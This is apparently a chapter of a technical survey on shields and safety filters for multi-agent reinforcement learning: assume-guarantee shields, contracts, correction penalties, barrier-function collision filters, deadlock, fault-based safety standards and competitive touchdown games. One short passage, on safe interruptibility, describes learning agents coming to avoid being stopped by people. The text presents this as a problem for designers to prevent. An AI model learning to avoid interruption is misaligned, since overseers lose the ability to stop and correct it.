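Without assumptions about the car behind, no shield exists for a car in the middle. The car behind could hit it, and in the model a damaged car comes to a standstill and can no longer control the gap ahead. Seeing the car behind would not help, because the middle car cannot stop it from crashing. Building the shields in order from the rear solves this. The rearmost car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it never hits the car ahead. The next car's shield assumes this guarantee and provides the same one to the car in front of it, and so on up the line. This is called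 assume-guarantee reasoning. The fixed order prevents circular reasoning, in which two agents' guarantees are justified only by each other.

Separate shields take much less time to compute than a centralised one. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a centralised shield for three cars, two of them controlled, and stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent of the work done. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 m, the centralised shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. A separate shield for the full range of gaps took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it protected all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

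The promises also make learning easier. A car that will not be hit from behind is affected only by the cars ahead, so the cars can train one at a time, from front to back. Each learns behind cars whose policies no longer change, which removes nonstationarity. However, each car minimises only its own gap, even if a different choice would help the cars behind it.

The score for a 100-second run is the sum of the gaps between cars, and lower is better. Cars trained one at a time scored 26,435, an average gap of about 29 m, while shielded cars acting at random had an average gap of about 80 m. A single learner that chose the joint action for all nine cars did hardly better than random. The best unshielded MAPPO policy scored 16,854, an average gap of at most 19 m, but it did so by driving very close, at some risk of a crash.

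In some tasks, the agents have no natural order because each has to rely on the others. Adalat and colleagues handle these tasks with contracts. A contract gives every agent a promise to keep, and together the promises must imply the team's safety rule. The algorithm checks the promises together by looking for a set of states in which every agent has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises and leads to a state in the set. If the starting state is in this set, the promises can safely depend on one another in a circle. Each agent must also be able to work out its own permitted actions from what it observes.

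In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises from its teammates, the runner's shield must assume that one of them might step off a plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If both teammates promise in a contract to stay on their plates, the shield lets the runner through.

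A contract cannot remove the limit at the crossing. If robot 2 promises to wait, robot 1 may go, but the pair still has at most two joint actions. The method adds a choice between contracts. Before training, it builds a library of contracts that pass the check. During training, it tries them in turn and increasingly selects those with the best recent team return. It switches contracts only between episodes, so all robots follow the same contract at any time. Adalat and colleagues prove that the robots can still achieve the best safe return if at least one contract in the library permits an optimal safe policy.

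In three of the six test tasks, ordinary separate shields could not enforce the chosen safety rule. In the other three, contracts raised the reward closer to that of a shielded central controller. The library search considered up to 12,001 contracts for a task, and between 1 and 390 passed. But the main tests used only two or three learning agents, and each check covers the state of the whole team. Contracts therefore restrict agents less than separate shields do, but they lack the scaling advantage of Brorholt and colleagues' method.

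### Who pays for a correction

When a shield changes one agent's action because of what another proposed, the designer has to decide which of them receives the correction penalty. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalise only the agents whose actions the shield changes. If two robots at a crossing both propose to go, the shield can hold back either one, and only the robot it holds back is penalised.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for getting through and nothing for waiting, the correction penalty is 1, and the other robot proposes to go with probability p. Proposing to go then has the following average value.

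| If both propose to go | Value of proposing to go |
|---|---|
| The shield always holds back robot 2, which pays | 1 for robot 1, 1 − 2p for robot 2 |
| The shield holds back either at random, and that robot pays | 1 − p for each |
| The shield holds back either at random, and both pay | 1 − 1.5p for each |

Under the first rule, robot 1 learns to go every time, so p is 1 for robot 2, which learns to wait. The robots have in effect learned a right of way from the shield. Under the second rule, going is never worse than waiting, so both robots can keep proposing to go and the shield has to keep intervening. Penalising both robots gives each a reason to wait if the other usually goes, but it does not determine which should yield.

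With decentralised shields, each agent is penalised only for its own proposals. If robot 1 has the right of way, robot 2's shield blocks "go" whether or not robot 1 moves, so robot 2 gets the same result each time. In their 2022 experiments, Melcer and colleagues stored every correction twice, once as the executed action with its actual reward and once as the proposed action with 10 points taken off. A centralised shield may allow a proposal one moment and block it the next because of something the agent cannot see. In their 2024 paper, Melcer and colleagues suggest that this looks to the learner like a changing environment and may cancel out the benefit of the centralised shield's extra freedom. Their flashlight results are mixed. On the large grid, shields with one step of memory beat the centralised shield, whose results varied widely between runs, but on the small grid the centralised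 shield did better.

A correction also affects agents that receive no penalty. Suppose robot 2 proposes to go in half of all encounters and its shield always stops it. Robot 1 gets through every time, so if success earns 10 points, it learns that going is worth 10. If a crash loses 10 points, going would be worth zero on average without robot 2's shield. Robot 1's policy therefore depends on that shield. Switching it off would make the policy dangerous, even though robot 1's own shield had never corrected robot 1.

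A related problem is that interrupting one agent can change what the others learn. If a supervisor often stops one warehouse robot in a certain aisle, the robots behind it lose time there and may learn to avoid the aisle, although nobody stopped them. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced safe interruptibility, the requirement that an agent should not learn to avoid being stopped from outside, for example by a person. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes a version of this requirement for several learners.

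A correction penalty is meant to teach a robot to avoid corrections by proposing safe actions, but a person's decision to stop a robot should not teach it or its teammates to avoid being stopped. A designer who uses both the penalty and human stops should therefore record stops separately from the shield's corrections and penalize only the corrections. Even without a penalty, a supervisor's stops are not neutral, because the robots in the aisle still lose time.

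## Collision filters for teams of moving robots

Most collision filters for teams of continuously moving robots limit how fast any two robots can approach each other. They use a control barrier function like the one that slowed a single robot near a wall, but the obstacle is now another moving robot, which may have its own filter.

### One limit for two robots

Suppose two robots are at positions p₁ and p₂, and their centres must stay at least a distance D apart. The clearance between them is

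$$h = \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert - D$$

If each robot can set its velocity directly, the clearance changes at the rate n·(v₁ − v₂), where n is the unit vector that points from robot 2 to robot 1. The barrier condition then becomes

$$n^{\top}(v_1 - v_2) \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad c_1 + c_2 \le \alpha h$$

Here c₁ and c₂ are the speeds at which each robot moves towards the other. With 1.5 m of clearance and a barrier rate α of 1 per second, the robots may close the gap at up to 1.5 m/s. If both proposed speeds are 1 m/s, the robots would close at 2 m/s, which is 0.5 m/s too fast. The condition restricts only the sum c₁ + c₂, so the designer has to decide which robot slows down and by how much.

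| Rule | Speed of each robot | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| One filter sees both proposals and changes them as little as possible | 0.75 m/s | 1.5 m/s, exactly the limit |
| Each robot may use half the limit | 0.75 m/s | 1.5 m/s, exactly the limit |
| Each filter assumes that the other robot will keep moving at 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s, slower than necessary |
| Each filter assumes that the other robot is standing still | 1 m/s | 2.0 m/s, which breaks the condition |

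The first two rules give the same result here only because the proposals are equal. If robot 1 proposes 1.2 m/s and robot 2 proposes 0.2 m/s, the sum is within the limit, and a filter that sees both proposals does not change them. If each robot is instead allowed half the limit, robot 1 has to slow to 0.75 m/s, although robot 2 is using little of its half.

The third rule is cautious in the first step but can fail in the next. After a tenth of a second the clearance is 1.4 m, and each robot observes the other approaching at 0.5 m/s. Each filter then allows 0.9 m/s, so the robots close at 1.8 m/s and break the condition.

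The robots' shares of each limit need not be equal. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) describes earlier filters that divide each limit in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits. The paper's own filter gives the larger share to the vehicle with the other one ahead of it. A car 10 m behind another gets about 76 per cent of the room that the pair may use up. An equal split would reserve half of that room for the front car, which does not need it because it is driving away.

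### Two neighbours at once

A limit that each pair of robots can meet separately can be impossible for three robots to meet together. Suppose a robot has a 0.5 m gap on its left and right, and a neighbour approaches from each side at 1 m/s. With a barrier rate of 1 per second, each gap may close at no more than 0.5 m/s. The robot would have to move right at 0.5 m/s or more to protect the left gap and, at the same time, left at 0.5 m/s or more to protect the right gap. Moving forwards or backwards does not help, because at that moment it changes neither gap.

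The conflict disappears if the neighbours slow down too. With equal sharing, no robot may approach another at more than 0.25 m/s, and all three can satisfy every limit by standing still. So if robots can stop instantly and each does its share, they always have a permitted action. But real vehicles need some distance to stop, and an aircraft has to keep flying.

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, using simulated air taxis that cannot fly slower than 30 m/s. They used reachability analysis to compute the maximal safe set for a pair of aircraft, and two aircraft that started near the edge of this set avoided each other. When they added a third, the aircraft came closer than the required separation, even though every pair started inside its safe set and all three maneuvered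 to keep apart.

States like this, which are safe for each pair but not for the group, are called leaky corners. Finding them exactly requires a computation for the whole group. The model for two air taxis has five state variables and took up to an hour to solve on a graphics processor. Three air taxis would need nine variables, which is more than exact grid methods can usually handle.

### Deadlock

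A filter can also keep every robot safe but leave them all stuck. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor and each must get past the other. The filter lowers the permitted closing speed as the gap shrinks, so they slow down and stop nose to nose. Standing still satisfies the barrier condition and is the permitted action closest to driving forwards, so the filter never makes either robot back up.

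Robots can also deadlock in open space. If two robots propose to drive straight at each other, the filter removes their speed towards each other, and they stop because they have no sideways motion. If one of them also proposes to move slightly to the side, the filter leaves the sideways motion unchanged and the robots can slide past each other. That motion has to come from the policy, so preventing deadlock is partly a learning problem.

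Crude models of the robots' shapes make deadlock more likely. Many filters treat each robot as a disk, which makes distances easy to calculate. But a disk that covers a car 4.6 m long and 2 m wide is about 5 m across, so two such cars side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide would count as overlapping. Xu and colleagues warn that approximations like this can reduce the flow of traffic or stop it.

### Teaching the policy to avoid conflicts

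Choi and colleagues train the policy to avoid situations in which the pairwise limits could conflict, and use a filter to handle the remaining encounters. They do not try to compute the safe set for a whole group.

Their method protects an aircraft when every neighbour is in its pairwise safe set and at most one is near enough to force a collision by flying as dangerously as possible. The aircraft can coordinate with that neighbour, and the others are far enough away to avoid the aircraft whatever it does. A neighbour becomes a potential threat within the conflict range, which is 1.0 m for small drones that must stay 0.5 m apart and about 1.4 km for air taxis that must stay 670 m apart.

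The condition does not prevent the neighbours' own manoeuvres from interfering with one another, so the formal guarantee covers only pairs.

During training, an agent receives a penalty when more than one other agent is within its conflict range and approaching. The penalty grows with how near the others are and how fast they approach. There is no penalty for a single close neighbour, because the filter can deal with it. At each step, the filter considers only the neighbour that poses the most urgent threat. If two agents are each other's most urgent threat, they separately solve the same problem for their joint action, and each executes its own part. This requires each agent to have the other's proposed action.

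The filter was off for the first half of training so that agents could explore freely. The required separation then increased gradually to its full value. Training was therefore not collision-free, though it took place entirely in simulation.

Choi and colleagues compared ways of training simulated drones and kept the filter on in every test. The table shows results for six drones that each had to pass three waypoints, two of which they shared.

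| Training | Waypoints reached | Time with several drones in conflict range |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 2.11 | 21.9% |
| Filter at full strength, no penalty | 2.20 | 17.1% |
| Filter phased in, no penalty | 2.33 | 16.9% |
| Filter phased in, correction penalty | 1.74 | 6.9% |
| Filter phased in, conflict penalty | 2.42 | 15.1% |

No drone violated the required separation in these tests. The correction penalty was the most effective at keeping the drones apart, but drones trained with it reached the fewest waypoints, as expected when the best route requires flying close to others. The conflict penalty gave the best result, although its lead over training with no penalty was small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.2 waypoints).

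The method was trained with teams of four drones but also worked with eight, which had to swap between two lines. They reached all their goals and stayed far enough apart throughout. With a conventional barrier filter, drones were too close in about 9 per cent of the recorded data, and a method that learns its barrier did no better.

In flight tests with three real Crazyflie drones, a team whose policy had trained with the filter finished in 13 seconds. A team that had trained without it took 25 seconds, because the filter, active during the flight, kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using, and that drone had to approach it again.

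Air taxis are a harder test because they cannot stop and wait. Choi and colleagues simulated eight of them merging into one corridor and sixteen on two crossing routes. The table gives the share of the recorded data with near-collisions, meaning that two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet (about 460 m) apart.

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
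|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both cases. Near-collisions became rarer in the merging traffic but hardly changed at the crossing. They did not disappear in either case, which is consistent with a guarantee that covers only pairs.

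### Limits that a vehicle can always meet

A barrier condition is infeasible when no action within the robot's limits satisfies it. This can happen even with one obstacle if the barrier ignores stopping distance. At 1.5 m from a stopped vehicle, a clearance barrier with a rate of 2 per second allows a speed of 3 m/s, but a robot with a maximum deceleration of 2 m/s² needs 2.25 m to stop from that speed.

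Xu and colleagues designed a filter for connected cars, which share their positions and routes by radio, that always has a solution. At each step, the filter predicts what would happen if every car braked as hard as possible and steered along its route until it stopped. The barrier value B is the smallest clearance along that prediction, after subtracting a small margin. The next state must then satisfy

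$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k)$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this reserve the cars may use up in one step. A car that travels at 3 m/s with the same brakes, 4 m from a stopped vehicle, would stop with 1.75 m to spare. With λ = 0.5 and no extra margin, its next action must leave at least 0.875 m to spare.

If B is zero or positive for every pair of cars and every lane boundary, braking satisfies all the limits at once and leads to a state in which braking will satisfy them again. This property, called recursive feasibility, rules out the conflict between two neighbours, as long as all the cars start in a state from which braking is safe.

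Each car can compute its own action from the states and routes that the cars broadcast once per step, without needing to exchange proposals. If a pair may lose 1 m of its smallest predicted clearance, for example, one car could use up 0.76 m and the other 0.24 m. Both measure this along a direction they calculate from the same broadcast, so the two amounts cannot add up to more than 1 m. The guarantee assumes that the broadcasts arrive without delay, every car cooperates, and the motion model is exact at each time step.

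Xu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated copies of a real roundabout with 16 cars and a real intersection with 12. They used ten deliberately unsafe policies and ran 60 one-minute simulations with each filter. A run loses its guarantee if braking would no longer keep all the required clearances.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Emergency braking per 1,000 car-steps | Cars reaching their exit per second |
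|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step barrier with exact car shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step barrier from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Braking prediction, simple equal split | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Accept the proposal or brake | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Braking prediction, new split | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |
| Braking prediction, one central filter | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 |

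With a one-step barrier, every collision followed a step in which the barrier's condition could not be met. Looking ahead until the cars had stopped solved this problem, but using exact car shapes did not. Simply accepting a proposal or braking was as safe as the new filter and moved nearly as many cars, but it triggered emergency braking about twenty times as often.

In these tests, the central filter took 81 ms per step, compared with 13 ms for the separate filters, and with 20 or more cars it could not finish within the 100 ms available. With separate filters, the cars broadcast their routes, unlike robots whose shields cannot communicate, and their average speed was at most 5 per cent lower than with the central filter, even in dense traffic.

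The original policies had trained without a filter and collided often. Xu and colleagues continued training them for 100 iterations with the filter on, on the familiar map and on a new one. The learner stored the actions it proposed and received a penalty when the filter corrected them. None of the 20 runs had a collision, while policies that continued with their original reward and no filter averaged 2.29 collisions per kilometre during this stage. Since the guarantee does not depend on the policy, the filter could in principle have run from the start.

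Training with the filter also improved the policies themselves. Their collision rate with the filter switched off fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, and the share of their actions that the filter changed fell from 13.7 to 6.1 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings of the roundabout with simulated cars that used the filter. None collided, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. The cars saved most of this time by entering smaller gaps. Human drivers had an even chance of pulling out when the next car was 3.9 seconds away, compared with 1.4 seconds for the simulated cars. The filter has no rule about right of way, so cars already on the roundabout sometimes had to brake. The simulation contained no pedestrians or cyclists, and every vehicle was connected.

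### Barriers as a reward

A designer can also use a barrier to calculate rewards without changing any action. Xu and Alrifaee (2026) did this in *Beyond Safety Filtering* for small simulated cars at an intersection. At each step, they checked the cars' joint action against the barrier condition. An action that met the condition received no penalty, and the penalty for a violation grew with its size, up to a maximum. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a violation of 0.1 received half the maximum penalty.

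No filter ran during training or testing, so cars collided in both and restarted from an entrance. Xu and Alrifaee gave each policy a point when a car reached its exit, and subtracted a point for a collision and a small amount for harsh driving. They compared the barrier reward with a penalty based on distance and one based on time to collision.

| Reward | Average score over all settings | Best score | Correction a filter would have made |
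|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column shows the policy with the best score. The barrier reward was much easier to tune, since every setting gave a positive score. The average depends partly on which settings the researchers chose. The best time-to-collision policy scored within about 10 per cent of the best barrier policy.

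The advantage was smaller in later experiments by Xu and colleagues, who trained policies with a similar one-step barrier reward and tested them without a filter. On familiar roads, these policies collided 0.71 times per kilometre, compared with 0.86 for policies trained with a time-to-collision reward. On unfamiliar roads, they collided more often, 1.61 times per kilometre compared with 1.27. A reward based on the braking prediction reduced the rates to 0.05 on familiar roads and 0.59 on unfamiliar ones. A one-step condition penalises an action only when a violation is imminent, whereas the braking prediction penalises it as soon as braking would no longer be enough. The braking-based reward still did not make training safe, because its policies were colliding about once every 2 km at the end of training.

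### Barriers inside the policy

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) splits the decision into two levels. A high-level policy chooses a skill for each vehicle, which is a short behaviour that runs until it is complete or times out. A low-level policy carries out the skill by solving an optimisation problem at every step, subject to barrier conditions for nearby vehicles and road boundaries. The learner can adjust the problem's parameters, including how strict the barriers are, but cannot remove them, so high-level learning can concentrate on coordination.

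Tests of the method used 15 to 40 simulated vehicles on five road layouts. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road.

| Layout | With barriers and learned skill choice | Best of four earlier methods | With barriers and random skill choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 48% | 94% |
| Intersection | 97% | 73% | 86% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 85% | 68% |
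| Bottleneck | 99% | 75% | 65% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 11% | 91% |

The last column shows that barriers alone are not enough. When vehicles chose their skills at random with the barriers still active, success fell by about a third at the roundabout and the bottleneck. Replacing the barriers with a conventional controller lowered success much further, to zero on four layouts and 14 per cent at the intersection.

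The barriers ran throughout training, and success was close to 100 per cent from the beginning. Ahmad and colleagues prove that vehicles stay safe if they start safely and continue to satisfy the barrier conditions. But the proof does not show that a vehicle with limited acceleration can always satisfy them. The braking prediction closes that gap. Versions of the method had success rates between 93 and 99 per cent after training, so it is more accurate to call its training nearly collision-free. The rates do not separate crashes from other failures, such as a vehicle getting stuck, so they do not show how often the barriers failed.

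### A predictive filter on each robot

Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, trained wheeled robots to move in formation. The team has a single target for the centre of the formation, and each robot works out its own path. Moving in formation keeps the robots close together, so collisions are a constant risk. The robots do not communicate. Each observes the distance and direction of two neighbours and of the nearest obstacle.

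Each robot has its own predictive filter, which also favours plans that use gentle controls and keep the robot away from its neighbours and the obstacle. The filter penalises closeness but does not enforce a minimum distance, and it does not require the plan to end in a set known to be safe. It therefore lacks the formal guarantee of the predictive filters described earlier, and the evidence for its safety comes from experiments.

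The filter ran throughout training, and Dawood and colleagues report no collisions. It also sped up learning. The average error in the formation fell below half a metre within 1,000 episodes, compared with about 4,000 without the filter.

Dawood and colleagues then tested the robots among obstacles in 1,000 simulated trials. The table also shows results for MASAC and MADDPG, two standard multi-agent algorithms, which they trained both with and without the filter.

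| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawood and colleagues, filter on | 96.2% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Same policy, filter off in testing | 96.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| MASAC, no filter | 51.8% | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| MASAC, filter on | 60.3% | 0% | 39.7% |
| MADDPG, no filter | 6.6% | 81.5% | 11.9% |
| MADDPG, filter on | 7.6% | 0% | 92.4% |

The filter eliminated collisions for all three learners, but mostly replaced them with delays. With MADDPG, nearly all the runs that would have ended in a crash ran out of time instead. Dawood and colleagues attribute many of these timeouts to the filter stopping the robots, which then got stuck. This deadlock was rare only when the policy itself coordinated the robots well.

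In two tests, the robots started face to face, an arrangement they had not encountered in training. Robots with the filter took about 46 seconds to reach the target and never collided. Robots trained with MASAC and no filter took 22 seconds but collided two or three times per test.

Dawood and colleagues also ran untrained policies, which propose more or less random actions, on physical robots, and the filter kept the robots from colliding. They did not complete the training on hardware, because training that took 25 hours in simulation would have taken about 100 hours in the real world. Policies trained in simulation later guided the real robots past obstacles without a collision, while robots using MASAC without a filter collided in every obstacle test.

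A filter that is strict enough for crowded places may be too strict elsewhere. In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the formation work, Elnagdi (2026) notes that a shield with fixed settings often makes a robot too cautious and hinders its learning. Elnagdi proposes a predictive shield with a second learner, the supervisor agent, that adjusts the shield's strictness as the robot moves. For example, such a supervisor could reduce a safety margin that would otherwise prevent the robot from passing through a narrow gap.

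According to the abstract, the adjustable shield behaves less conservatively and its solver fails less often. The abstract claims collision-free training for the formation robots but not for the adjustable shield. Like any filter that changes during training, the shield can make the task policy's environment appear to change unless the policy has information about the shield's current setting.

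## Agents that compete or carry no filter

When filters share avoidance between robots, each robot is protected only if the others do their share. In *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each pair's limit between the two robots, and only the two parts together restore the condition that keeps them apart. In the earlier example, two robots have 1.5 m of clearance and each may approach at up to 0.75 m/s. If robot 2 has no filter and drives toward robot 1 at 2 m/s, robot 1's filter still lets it advance at 0.75 m/s. The gap then closes at 2.75 m/s instead of the permitted 1.5 m/s, and the robots touch after about 0.6 seconds. Robot 1 may have had room to back away, but its filter never makes it retreat while any clearance remains, because its half of the limit does not fall below zero.

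A filter can instead assume that the other robots will take the most dangerous actions available to them. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) describes such a filter for a robot that does not know what the others will do next. If robot 2 can drive at up to 2 m/s, robot 1's speed towards it can be at most 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 m/s, so robot 1 has to back away at 0.5 m/s or more. As the gap approaches zero, the required retreat speed rises to 2 m/s. This works only if robot 1 is at least as fast as robot 2 and has free space behind it, so it does not work for a robot in a corner.

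### Three standards of safety

Whether a filter has failed when another machine hits a cornered robot depends on what the designer set out to guarantee.

| Standard | What the filter assumes about others | A robot standing still in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Safe whatever the others do | Only physical limits, such as a top speed | Already unsafe, so the filter should have kept it out of the corner |
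| Safe if the others obey stated rules | For example, that they brake in time | Safe until another machine breaks a rule |
| Never at fault | Often no more than a top speed | Meets the standard even if another machine hits it |

An agent often cannot guarantee that it will avoid every collision, whatever other agents do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a highway with other cars on every side. No action by that car can ensure that none of the others will hit it, and a car required to avoid such situations would have to stay in the parking lot.

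Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It has five rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way by force, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. For a car that follows another at speed v_r while the front car drives at v_f, the smallest safe distance is

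$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

During the response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the minimum safe distance is 56.5 m. If the front car could stop instantly, it would be 81.5 m. A larger b_max allows for harder braking by the front car but makes traffic sparser, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. They prove that no accidents happen if everyone keeps to the assumptions and responds properly. If a collision happens, the driver who failed to respond properly is responsible.

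*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) defines a robot as safe if it is never to blame for a collision. The basic version of this definition, passive safety, requires only that the robot is at rest whenever a moving obstacle touches it, so a stopped robot needs no clearance. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s can brake at 2 m/s², and obstacles move at up to 2 m/s. The robot needs 0.25 m to stop, and an obstacle can cover 1 m in that time, so the robot must start braking by the time they are 1.25 m apart, ignoring reaction delays.

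Passive safety lets a robot stop right in front of a vehicle that cannot brake in time. Mitsch and colleagues also define passive friendly safety, under which the robot must leave others enough room to stop. A vehicle that moves at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and takes half a second to react needs 2 m to stop, so under this standard the robot may park in a corner 3 m ahead of it but not 1 m ahead.

Fault-based standards also differ on whether a robot must avoid a collision that another agent would cause. Passive safety allows the robot to stay where it is and be hit, even if it could escape. The last rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires it to move if it can do so without causing another accident. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the safety requirement to legal or passive safety, which don't count unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations. A robot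 proven safe under either standard may therefore still have collisions.

The choice of standard matters more during training. An unfiltered learner that explores at random may break any traffic rule at any step, even though it is not hostile, so a filter that relies on those rules gives nearby agents little protection. If every learner runs the same rule-based filter, each follows the rules no matter how bad the actions it proposes are.

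### A game that punishes unsafe play

Wu and colleagues study robots with directly opposed goals. Their running example is a touchdown game between two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots. The robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3.0 m field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The general form is a safety-critical Markov game. Each player has two safety margins. One depends only on its own state, such as its distance from the field boundary. The other depends on both players, such as the distance between them. The player violates safety when either margin is negative.

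A collision makes the shared margin negative for both robots, so the game needs a rule for deciding which one is at fault. In the touchdown game, the robot that was moving faster towards the other is at fault and loses. A cornered robot that stands still therefore wins if an opponent charges into it. The rule has the same weakness as passive safety, since a robot could win by stopping abruptly in front of an opponent that cannot brake in time.

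Because one player's loss is always the other's win, the game is zero-sum. It has a value V*, the average payoff that player 1 can secure against any opponent. The exploitability of a policy π¹ is the amount by which its worst-case payoff falls short of this value:

$$\text{expl}(\pi^1) = V^* - \inf_{\pi^2} J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$$

where J is player 1's expected payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who chooses paper, so that policy has an exploitability of 1. Choosing at random has an exploitability of 0. In a zero-sum game, policies with zero exploitability form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

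### The equilibrium argument

The filter in the theorem meets the strictest of the three standards. Player i's safe actions are those that keep it in its maximal safe set Ω^{i*} whatever the opponent does:

$$A^i_{\text{safe}}(s) = \big\{a^i : P(\Omega^{i*} \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}) = 1 \ \text{ for every opponent action } a^{-i}\big\}$$

A perfect filter is a least restrictive filter for these actions. In the filtered game, each player's proposals pass through its own perfect filter.

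According to the theorem, if the players' policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, the filtered policies are also in equilibrium in the original game restricted to safe policies. If they were not, one player could gain by switching to another safe policy. That player could gain just as much in the filtered game by proposing the same actions, which its filter would leave unchanged, so the filtered game would not have been in equilibrium. The single-agent theorem also relies on the filter leaving safe actions unchanged.

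Wu and colleagues leave open how far from equilibrium the players could end up if their filters or policies are imperfect. Their theorem also compares a policy only with opponents that play safely. A perfect filter would still protect the robot from a reckless opponent, but the robot might lose the game. An opponent without a filter could charge, and the robot's filter would make the robot give way every time, so the opponent would gain ground without causing a collision that would be its fault.

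The theorem also requires a starting state from which both players can stay safe against any opponent. This requirement is hard to meet on a small field. If two robots are equally fast and one is willing to ram the other, it can probably corner its target eventually, so there may be few or no states from which the target can avoid contact forever.

### Touchdown games in simulation

Wu and colleagues first train a filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. They then train the competing policies with this filter in place and keep it on during deployment. They use no correction penalty. In about a third of the parallel simulations, a policy plays against an earlier version of one of the policies, so that it doesn't adapt to a single opponent.

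Wu and colleagues compared this method with eight others. Four train without a filter. Of these, one ends the episode at a violation, one subtracts a penalty, and two, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, keep expected violations within a budget. The other four use the same trained policies but add the filter in deployment. They trained each method with five random seeds, and all nine played one another. They also ran an asymmetric game, in which an attacker has to reach a line before time runs out and a defender tries to stop it. The safe rate is the share of games in which the robot did not violate its own margins.

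| Training | Filter in deployment | Symmetric: wins | Symmetric: safe | Asymmetric: wins | Asymmetric: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Violation penalty | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Violation penalty | Yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
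| CPO | No | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| CPO | Yes | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training raised every safe rate by 3 to 22 percentage points but hardly changed the win rates. The best of these policies won 53.5 per cent of its games, compared with 76.5 per cent for filtered training. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter often interrupts them.

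The filter reduced performance more in the asymmetric game. The early-termination policies won 68.1 per cent of their games without the filter and 46.0 per cent with it, while their safe rate stayed at about 69 per cent. Their win rate without the filter varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, but a drop of 22 points is still large. Two of the other three methods also won less often with the filter. The drone that gained a filter only after training lost about a tenth of its return. Interruptions probably do more harm when there is an opponent, because the opponent can use the time.

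During filtered training, the robots still violated a safety margin in about 10 per cent of symmetric games and 12 per cent of asymmetric ones, so the learned filter was well short of the perfect one in the theorem. These rates combine falls and collisions, and the opponent may have been at fault in some of the collisions.

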